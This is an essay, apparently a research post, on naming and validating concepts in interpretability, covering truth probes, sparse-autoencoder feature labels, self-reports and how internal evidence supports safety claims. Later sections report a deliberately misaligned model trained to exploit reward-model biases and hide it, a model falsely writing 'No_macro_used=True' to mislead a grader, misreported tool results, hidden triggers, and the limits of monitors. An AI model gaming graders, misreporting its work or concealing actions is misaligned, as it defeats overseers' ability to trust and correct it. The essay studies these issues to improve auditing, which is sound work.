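Chang's example is Josiah Wedgwood, an 18th-century potter who wanted to measure the heat of his kilns. Mercury boils well below kiln temperatures, so Wedgwood measured how much pieces of clay shrank, on a scale that began at red heat. The clay and mercury scales didn't overlap, so the overlap condition couldn't connect them. People still had good reason to think that both measured temperature, because leaving an object on the same fire for longer takes it from the mercury range into the clay range, and leaving it in cold air brings it back.

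This everyday knowledge also exposed errors. Wedgwood later used the expansion of silver to convert his scale to Fahrenheit, and got 21,877°F for one furnace. The chemist John Daniell objected that anyone who works with silver crucibles knows silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat. Its melting point therefore could not be four and a half times as high as red heat. Chang concludes that careful operational work can join concepts as well as separate them, and gives science as much unity as nature allows.

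Pluralists about constructs take a similar view of psychological properties and, by extension, of features. They keep several concepts under one everyday name as long as each supports its own predictions, and they merge some of them when the evidence supports doing so. Unifiers, like Hempel, start with one concept and look for a theory that explains why its tests disagree.

Psychologists have named the error that each side risks. The jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Calling both a lease detector and a patent detector "legal language" risks this error. The jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley named in 1927, is assuming that two things differ because they have different names. Labeling the same unit "contract wording" in one paper and "legal language" in another risks this one. Strict operationalism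 avoids jingle errors but leads to many jangle errors.

### Truth in negated sentences

Researchers have trained many probes to separate true statements from false ones, partly in the hope of detecting lies. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30B using affirmative statements about subjects such as animals and cities. The last-layer probes correctly classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts, a subject left out of their training data. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 40.8%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training sentences.

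Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation with two directions. Along a general direction g, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other. Along a polarity-sensitive direction q, the sides swap when the sentence is negated. In a simplified version, let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Truth then contributes this to the activation:

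t·a·g + t·p·b·q

Here a and b are the strengths of the two directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles. A probe that trains only on affirmative sentences can't tell the directions apart, because p is always +1. It learns the mixture a·g + b·q, and its score for a new statement is

t(a² + p·b²)

For a negated sentence this is t(a² − b²), which has the wrong sign whenever b is larger than a.

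The strengths of the two directions vary with the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that at layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. Using these as b² and a² gives a score of −0.28t on negated sentences, so true ones look false. Real probes trained on affirmative sentences likewise got almost every negated one backwards from layer 4 to layer 10. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions were about equally strong. In the middle layers the general direction became stronger, and the probe worked on both kinds of sentence. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing.

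This result supports the unifier, because a theory with one general truth direction and one confounding direction explains where the tests disagree and where they stop disagreeing. Poulis and colleagues trained probes for 32 layers, nine tasks and two main ways of prompting, so a strict operationalist, for whom each test defines its own concept, would have to count 576 concepts of truth in one model.

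Other failures don't have such a simple explanation. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about which of two cities are in a country, and it scored 0.57 on claims about five cities, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one.

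*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but they scored close to chance on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them.

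That result doesn't show that the model has one general concept of truth. Suppose truth moves activations along (1, 0) for plain facts and along (0, 1) for sycophantic answers. These directions are at right angles, but a probe that reads along (1, 1) classifies both kinds of statement correctly. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be mixtures of this kind. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, one of its authors conceded that its general direction could also be a combination of other features. Ying and colleagues also found five general directions, all at right angles to one another, that each worked across the datasets, so it is misleading to speak of "the" general truth direction.

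After removing the general directions, they found others that worked for one kind of truth and were nearly useless for the rest. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, as the pluralist holds. Steering Llama 3.1 8B gave this conclusion some support. On 1,024 factual questions, the specific directions raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and steering at a different layer or strength might change them.

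Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for different things. In one of the datasets, the model is told to pretend to be dishonest, and its true statements are labelled as lies because they break the instruction. A probe for truth should fail that test. Friedman and Duede point out that "widely believed by experts" would fit most training statements as well as "true" does. Only statements on which experts are wrong could distinguish the two. Asking a model whether a statement is true is another test. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive Dissonance* that the model's answers sometimes disagree with probes, which tend to be more accurate. Some researchers' inference that models lie is valid only if both tests measure what the model believes.

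The case for a single concept would be much stronger if a direction learned only from other kinds of statement could detect sycophantic lies, and if changing that direction altered the model's answers to every kind of question. So far the evidence supports using one name for affirmative and negated facts in the middle layers, and separate names for plain falsehood and sycophantic lying.

### What activates a feature and what it causes

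A feature's label can come from the texts that activate it or from the words it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of label. One feature in the paper activates on text about business competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. The two labels together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

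One study tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one written while the researchers amplified the feature and two written while they amplified other features, and had to pick the set that matched the label. On one group of SAE features from Gemma 2, labels based on activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time and labels based on the words the feature promotes passed 56.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The labels based on activating texts usually did better on the input test. Labels that combined both kinds of information usually did best on both tests.

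The researchers also compared pairs of labels by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output label is a broader version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Passing both tests is fairly easy, so some of the last group may simply have bad labels. But more than half of the features had labels that differed in some way.

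Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a sharper division between what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. They listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes according to the logit lens. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens activating it most strongly that are on this list, and its output score reflects how much amplifying the feature makes the model favour a token on the list. Few features in Gemma 2 scored high on both. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. For example, a feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared. A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of zero, but amplifying it made the model write fluent sentences about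 hair.

Dropping features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective as in earlier published results. The gain over unfiltered features in the same experiment was smaller, from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Still, people who choose steering features by input label will often choose the wrong ones.

A strict operationalist would give the business feature two names, one for each test. This keeps people from expecting a "business competition" feature to produce text about business, but it loses the connection that explains the feature. A unifier would look for one label that covers both results, such as "conflict in business". A pluralist would keep both the input and output descriptions, whether or not anyone finds a label that joins them.

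A single label would be enough if researchers could write it from the promoted words alone and use it to predict which unseen texts activate the feature, including against hard negatives. A little evidence suggests this can work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used promoted words to write inputs for features that had never activated on the available text. Among the features that read the model's main activations, they activated 62%. But they made about 1,600 attempts per feature, so one success is weak evidence that the words describe the feature well. For now, a two-part description is safer.

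### Features that split and absorb one another

The same property can also move between features when researchers train a new SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish splitting, which spreads one concept over several units, from absorption, in which a specialised unit also carries a broader property.

The SAE's sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of its feature activations, can cause absorption. Suppose legal language moves an activation along (1, 0), and details specific to leases move it along (0, 1). A statute gives (1, 0), and a lease, which is also legal, gives (1, 1). If the SAE has one feature for each direction, it rebuilds the lease by activating both at 1, and the penalty is 2λ. If the lease feature's direction is instead (0.71, 0.71), the SAE can rebuild the lease by activating that feature alone at 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary,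 in which the "legal language" feature stays at zero on every lease.

Anyone who defines legal language by that feature now has to say that leases aren't legal language. A strict operationalist can accept this by treating the feature in the new dictionary as a new concept, but then every retrained SAE introduces a new set of concepts. There seems to be no complete and final dictionary, so Hempel's word "endless" fits these concepts better than it fits concepts of length.

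A unifier can recover the property by measuring the whole reconstruction along (1, 0) instead of reading one feature. The lease then gets 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, the same as the statute. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) takes a similar approach to split features. It reports that features close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, and suggests selecting them together.

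The pluralist will reply that "lease" and "legal" are both useful, at different levels of detail. Researchers could use interventions to decide how much detail to keep. One name is enough if suppressing any feature in a family of legal features has the same effect on all legal texts, but the lease feature needs its own name if suppressing it changes only what the model writes about leases.

### A poor tool or a second concept

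In the language-steering benchmark, a raw activation direction scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the raw direction was applied at layer 20 and the SAE direction at layer 25, both at strength 5. This difference in layers makes the gap in scores much weaker evidence for two concepts.

Only a strict operationalist has to conclude there are two concepts of output language. A unifier can say that one tool works better than the other, just as a poor thermometer measures the same quantity as a good one, but less accurately. A pluralist can agree, because nothing so far suggests that the two directions support different predictions.

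To look for such a difference, researchers could make equal-sized changes along both directions at the same layer, then remove from the raw direction the component it shares with the SAE direction. If the remainder still changed the language, the raw direction would contain something the SAE direction lacks, and a second name might be justified.

### Asking a model and reading its activations

People sometimes ask models to rate their own states numerically, including in AI welfare assessments. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They had each of eight open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, hold 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, they asked the model for a rating, such as how happy it was from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer before the conversation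 continued.

The probes passed two checks that didn't involve ratings. When the researchers steered a model along a probe's direction, an outside judge usually noticed the intended change in the model's replies. When they told a model to reply in a particular way, such as the happiest way possible, the probe's score almost always rose.

The ratings were only weakly related to probe scores taken before the question. For three of the four states, ratings rose over the conversation while probe scores fell. A difference of one standard deviation in the earlier probe score went with a difference of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. The range was 0.09 to 0.33 when the researchers read the probe at the start of the model's answer instead.

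The question itself changed the state that the probe measured, typically shifting the probe score by about 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the score just as much.

Someone who thinks there is one concept can explain this much by supposing that the question disturbs a single state, as a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea. Steering along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, which suggests that the model uses that direction when it answers.

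But this doesn't explain why ratings are so often most closely associated with another state's probe. A rating was most closely associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had a 0.77 association with the interest probe and a 0.10 association with the wellbeing probe. Ratings of different states also correlated with one another at 0.23 on average, while the probe scores from before the question correlated at −0.10. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, this suggests that part of each rating comes from the method of asking.

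Bridgman's overlap condition, that two measures must agree where both apply, can't settle whether the rating and the probe measure the same concept. The researchers want to know about the model's state before it is asked for a rating, when no rating exists yet. Both measures apply at the start of the answer, but there the probe reads activations from the same step that produces the number, so it may partly detect the number itself.

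The pluralist and the strict operationalist both distinguish "self-rated happiness" from "happiness by the probe", and at present they are right. For a pluralist, the two could share a name if someone found a way of asking that made ratings follow the earlier probe score for the same state, and follow it more closely than the scores for other states. A strict operationalist would still see two concepts with a useful correlation. Larger models came no closer to meeting the pluralist's condition within the range tested. Martorell and Bianchi used only one wording and didn't let the models reason first, so a different format might come closer.

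### A rule for names

A workable rule is to put the test in the name at first, as in "truth, by a probe on affirmative sentences at layer 12". Researchers can shorten two such names to one when three conditions hold:

- The tests agree where both apply, including on cases chosen because they might disagree, such as negated sentences.
- The tests use different enough methods that the method alone is unlikely to produce the agreement.
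- An intervention that changes the result of one test changes the result of the other as expected.

If the tests disagree, researchers can still justify using one name if they have an explanation that predicts where the tests will disagree, as the polarity account does for negation. Without such an explanation, a disagreement that other researchers can reproduce is a reason to use separate names. Researchers who use a shared name should also state which kinds of cases have been checked, since tests that agree on simple facts may disagree on sycophantic lies.

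The rule will produce jangle errors, in which one property is mistaken for two because it has two names. Two laboratories may study the same property for years and miss each other's evidence. The rule also takes a lot of work to apply, because ten tests of deception make 45 pairs to compare. Researchers can reduce the work by comparing only the pairs that a particular claim depends on, but most of the other names will then stay long.

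## Which approach better supports claims about safety?

Which tests a developer needs to compare depends on what the developer wants to claim. Most safety claims that rest on a model's internals are of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | This model has a hidden motive that nobody suspected. | Follow-up work finds no such motive. |
| Detection | This monitor catches 90% of attempts to hide an error. | The monitor catches far fewer in fresh cases. |
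| Cause | The model hid the error because it expected to fool a grader. | The model still hides errors when it expects no grader. |
| Absence | This model never hides errors. | A single hidden error. |

Evidence that helps support one kind of claim can be nearly useless for another. If NLA text mentions a grader, auditors have a good reason to investigate, but they don't learn how often a monitor would catch the model cheating. If the text doesn't mention a grader, the model may still be taking one into account.

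### Finding something nobody was looking for

An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model can't write a test for the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much NLAs help in this situation, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (models that score another model's answers during training). Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

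An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the auditor. It had different combinations of tools in different runs, including conversation with the model, an NLA, an SAE and a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to go beyond noticing the chocolate and find the root cause, which was that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models.

In earlier work on the same exercise, agents with an SAE succeeded when the SAE's training data included the invented documents and failed when it didn't, so the SAE might have been little more than a way of searching the data. To rule this out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their NLA and their SAE on general text. Agents with the NLA could still find the root cause, even without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA text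 for the reply, and found the habit described as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE did not reliably help with any combination of tools. Agents that used it found features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

The result favours verbal explanations, although the NLA had some advantages that a real auditor might lack. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had some knowledge of the Oxford documents and may have drawn on that rather than on the activation it was describing. This hardly matters for discovery, because the audited model has the same knowledge. The choice of layer matters more, because an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which one to pick. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias.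 Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. It also didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because they often came across the invented paper almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched data from the later stages of training, where they expected to find the fault. A simple search can therefore work as well as an NLA, but only if the auditor knows which documents to search.

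A planted flaw may be a poor stand-in for one that arises by accident. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), results on planted behaviours can vary widely with how researchers trained the model, and it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, partly supports this worry. Results for some models trained on invented documents often failed to carry over to models trained in other ways. Tools also sometimes found relevant evidence that the auditing agent failed to use. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations, did not clearly help auditing agents.

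This is a good reason not to expect too much from NLAs, but it doesn't provide a better way to make discoveries. Nobody planted the Russian replies in Claude Opus 4.6, and NLA text led auditors to the faulty training data behind them. Auditors lose only the time they spend checking a false lead, whereas a test for the wrong property will miss the problem however often they run it. Treating the flaw as a construct helps later, once auditors have a candidate property and can work out what else should be true of the model if it has that property.

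### Catching a known problem at a stated rate

To support a claim that a monitor detects a problem, researchers have to measure how often it does so, which a description of a feature can't tell them. They need to run the monitor on examples with and without the problem and count how many of each it flags. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a diagnostic claim as weak if it rests on a correlation in the training data, and as moderate if the method does well on held-out data compared with a relevant baseline. For stronger support, researchers also need to test the method on other kinds of data, check that its scores are calibrated, and give competing methods the same labelled examples.

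The count has to include false alarms, because serious misbehaviour is probably rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and 1 transcript in 10,000 is harmful. In a million transcripts, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. A developer who reports only the 99% leaves out this second figure, which determines whether people can use the monitor.

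Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared detectors chosen by description with detectors trained on labelled examples. The detectors chosen by description were neurons already present in open-weight models, so they needed no extra training. Each of these neurons adds a fixed direction to the model's main activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. To find neurons for a given kind of harmful text, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search used the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description of the neuron, and the words that the Jacobian lens associates with its output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

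The lens was included because a description of what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap's companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the model's activation both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. The automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The same problem affects SAE labels, such as the "deception" labels on features that stayed inactive while a model lied.

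So verbal explanations are a reasonable way to choose a detector when there are no labelled examples, but labelled examples usually give a better one. Harmful text is fairly easy to label because people can read a passage and decide whether it is harmful. A motive that the model never states is harder to label, so researchers have to use staged cases, in which they told or trained the model to deceive. The resulting catch rate applies to staged deception. Whether it also applies to other deception depends on whether the two are the same property, and constructs are meant to address questions of this kind.

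Simple detectors also take less compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so it would write about five million tokens for a 10,000-token transcript, whereas a developer can easily run a probe on every token.

Nevertheless, Anthropic uses verbal methods for detection. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that the company's production monitors are based on tools that translate activations into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic wants such monitors because it expects to learn less from models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

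This practice suggests a good argument against relying on trained classifiers. They need examples of the misbehaviour, and a more capable model may misbehave in ways for which nobody has examples. A monitor that describes activations in words might catch new kinds of misbehaviour. However, a developer who wants to state how often it does so still has to test it on known cases, and the claim then rests on the number caught, whatever form the monitor's output takes. Few such counts are available at present. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

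### Explaining why a model did something

A direction that detects a behaviour well may not be part of its cause. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a steering direction from the six questions that Anthropic had used in its work on probes that detect such models. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering in random directions. If it had been part of the cause, steering along it should have changed the behaviour more. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

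When the rigged calculator returned 492, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491. Based on NLA text, Anthropic's auditors hypothesized that this happened because the model relied on an answer it had worked out before calling the tool. They used a different method to check that hypothesis.

To check this, the auditors made an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the problem. When it wrote its answer, the model used both its own result and the calculator's, but relied more on its own. The graph could have contradicted the hypothesis, for instance if the features for 91 had appeared only after the calculator returned its result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest working this way in general, using NLAs to produce hypotheses with little effort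 and more laborious methods to test them.

The evidence is good, but it doesn't include an intervention, and a gradient only estimates what a change would do. By Lamsiyah and colleagues' standards, a claim about mechanism has moderate support once a targeted intervention produces the predicted effect, and stronger support once researchers have also tested other routes to the same output. The auditors could have replaced the stored 491 with the model's stored result from a different sum, such as one that comes to 387. If the model then reported 387, that would show that the stored result can determine the answer.

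Neither the graph nor the proposed swap tests the auditors' other conclusion, that the model had not planned to deceive anyone. That conclusion rests only on where in the transcript the NLA text mentioned deception. The model's instructions required accurate reports, but they also said tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, so a model that wanted to conceal the conflict would have had reason to think it could. The auditors could repeat the task with the calculator's output visible to the user. If the model still reports 491 without mentioning the conflict, concealment becomes a less likely explanation.

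Auditors of Claude Mythos Preview found a harder case of the same kind. The model was told to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA text described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, though nothing in the model's own output mentioned a grader. The script is enough to show that the line is false, so only the claim about motive depends on the NLA. Auditors could easily test that claim by checking whether the line disappears when the instructions make clear that a person will read the whole script. Without evidence of this kind, the NLA's account of the motive is a plausible guess.

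Tests therefore support causal claims better than words do, though using a word such as "deceive" also requires a view of what else a deceptive model would do. Friedman and Duede's advice to vary the context is most useful here. *Would this change your answer?* offers another check on explanations by giving an interpretability tool to an agent that has to predict a model's behaviour, and measuring how much better it does than an agent without the tool. An explanation that identifies the real cause should help the agent predict behaviour in changed circumstances, whereas one that merely sounds right may not.

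A supporter of verbal explanations could reply that researchers who test activations often look for the cause in the wrong place. For the Russian replies, an intervention might have shown that a "Russian speaker" direction produced the Russian text. That finding would have been correct but of little use to anyone trying to fix the training data. The auditors used NLA text to find the mistake that Anthropic could correct.

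This is a fair criticism of people who equate causes with activations. But the auditors still had to confirm the explanation by finding the faulty data, which is also a test. Retraining the model without those examples would be a more direct test, although it would take far more compute than changing an activation.

### Showing that something is not there

A developer who runs 300 trials and sees no misbehaviour can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

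p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer:

| Independent trials with no hits | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

At a million conversations a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 bad ones. The limit is also higher if the trials aren't independent. If a developer samples ten replies to each of 30 prompts, and replies to the same prompt are nearly always alike, the sample is closer to 30 independent trials than to 300.

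The calculation also assumes that the developer would notice every case. If a monitor catches 60% of cases, the upper limit on the rate after 300 trials without an alarm is about 1.7%. If it catches 10%, the limit rises to about 10%. A developer who doesn't know the monitor's catch rate can't calculate the limit. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure of evaluation awareness found less awareness than the model openly voiced, which shows the risk of missing cases.

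Most importantly, the limit applies only to conditions like those the developer sampled. Suppose a model always misbehaves when it sees a certain trigger, and the trigger occurs in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations. A random sample of 300 conversations has a 74% chance of containing no trigger. If the developer writes the prompts and doesn't think of the trigger, the sample will almost certainly not contain it, and running more of the same prompts won't help. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even 30,000 staged trials may not show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one.

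Examining a model's internals can reveal knowledge that its developer claims is absent. Shone and Dunlap studied public models that other researchers had put through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Unlearning lowers a model's score on questions about the subject, so a developer might conclude from a low score that the knowledge is gone. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped show how.

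It is much harder to use internals to prove that a behaviour is absent. The most direct way would be to give a complete account of the model's mechanisms and show that none of them could produce the behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards such an account for years. Lindsey now describes a shift towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, so for some time developers will have to support claims of absence without a complete account.

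Verbal explanations are the weakest support for claims about safety, because a missing label or an NLA explanation that doesn't mention a property may only reflect the limits of the tool. A test can at least give a number. Treating the property as a construct also requires researchers to look for it in several ways and ask what each would miss. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same cases, for example because both respond to the topic of deception rather than to lying. A second monitor is therefore worth having only if researchers have reason to think it misses different cases.

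### Taking a test into new conditions

Every detection rate and every limit on a rate comes from a particular set of conditions, and developers usually want to apply it to other conditions. Josiah Wedgwood had this problem when he measured the heat of his kilns with a clay scale. He and everyone else wanted to know what its numbers meant in ordinary degrees, rather than treat it as a separate measure for firing pots. To connect the two scales, he used the expansion of silver, which he could measure both near the top of the mercury scale and near the bottom of the clay one.

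The conversion gave some absurdly high temperatures. John Daniell could object to them without a better thermometer because he knew roughly how much fuel and how strong a draught it takes to melt silver.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hasok Chang uses this case to develop a general account of how scientists extend concepts. A concept starts with a "secure net of uses" in a limited range of conditions. To extend it, scientists have to build a similar net in a neighbouring range and connect it credibly to the old one. Chang argues that well-defined operations are the most reliable way to do this, because scientists can check at each step whether the new uses fit together. These operations can include actions other than measurement, such as leaving an object on the fire for longer, and scientists can extend a concept this way without a finished theory.

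Suppose a developer has a probe for deception that works on short questions and answers, and wants to use it on an agent that works alone for several hours. On Chang's account, the developer should look for operations that work in both settings:

- Instructing the model to mislead someone should raise the probe's score in both settings, much as a fire heats both water and clay, and withdrawing the instruction should lower it.
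- Tasks of intermediate length, which people can still read in full and label by hand, can play the part of the silver.
- Rough practical knowledge can expose absurd results, as Daniell's did. If the probe gives its highest scores to an agent that is copying files, the developer should doubt the probe.

If these checks succeed, the developer has some reason to say that the probe still measures deception over several hours of work. If they fail, "deception in short answers" is a more accurate name for what it measures. The checks fit the construct position better than the other two positions. A strict operationalist has no grounds for expecting the probe to measure the same thing in both settings, and someone who relies on the word "deception" may never notice that the setting has changed.

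The comparison with Wedgwood has a serious weakness, however. He knew without his thermometer that fire heats clay, but researchers are much less certain that instructing a model to deceive puts it in the same internal state as deception it chooses for itself. If the states differ, the probe could pass every check on the list and still miss the deception that matters most. The construct approach depends on knowing how its tests are connected, and researchers don't yet know much about this for deception in language models.

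Developers can strengthen the connection by producing deception in several ways, for example through instructions, incentives and training, and checking whether the probe responds to all of them. Testing the probe on unstaged cases would help more. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. A probe built from staged deception should give high scores on the recorded cover-ups. If it doesn't, the developer shouldn't treat low scores from it as evidence that a model is honest.
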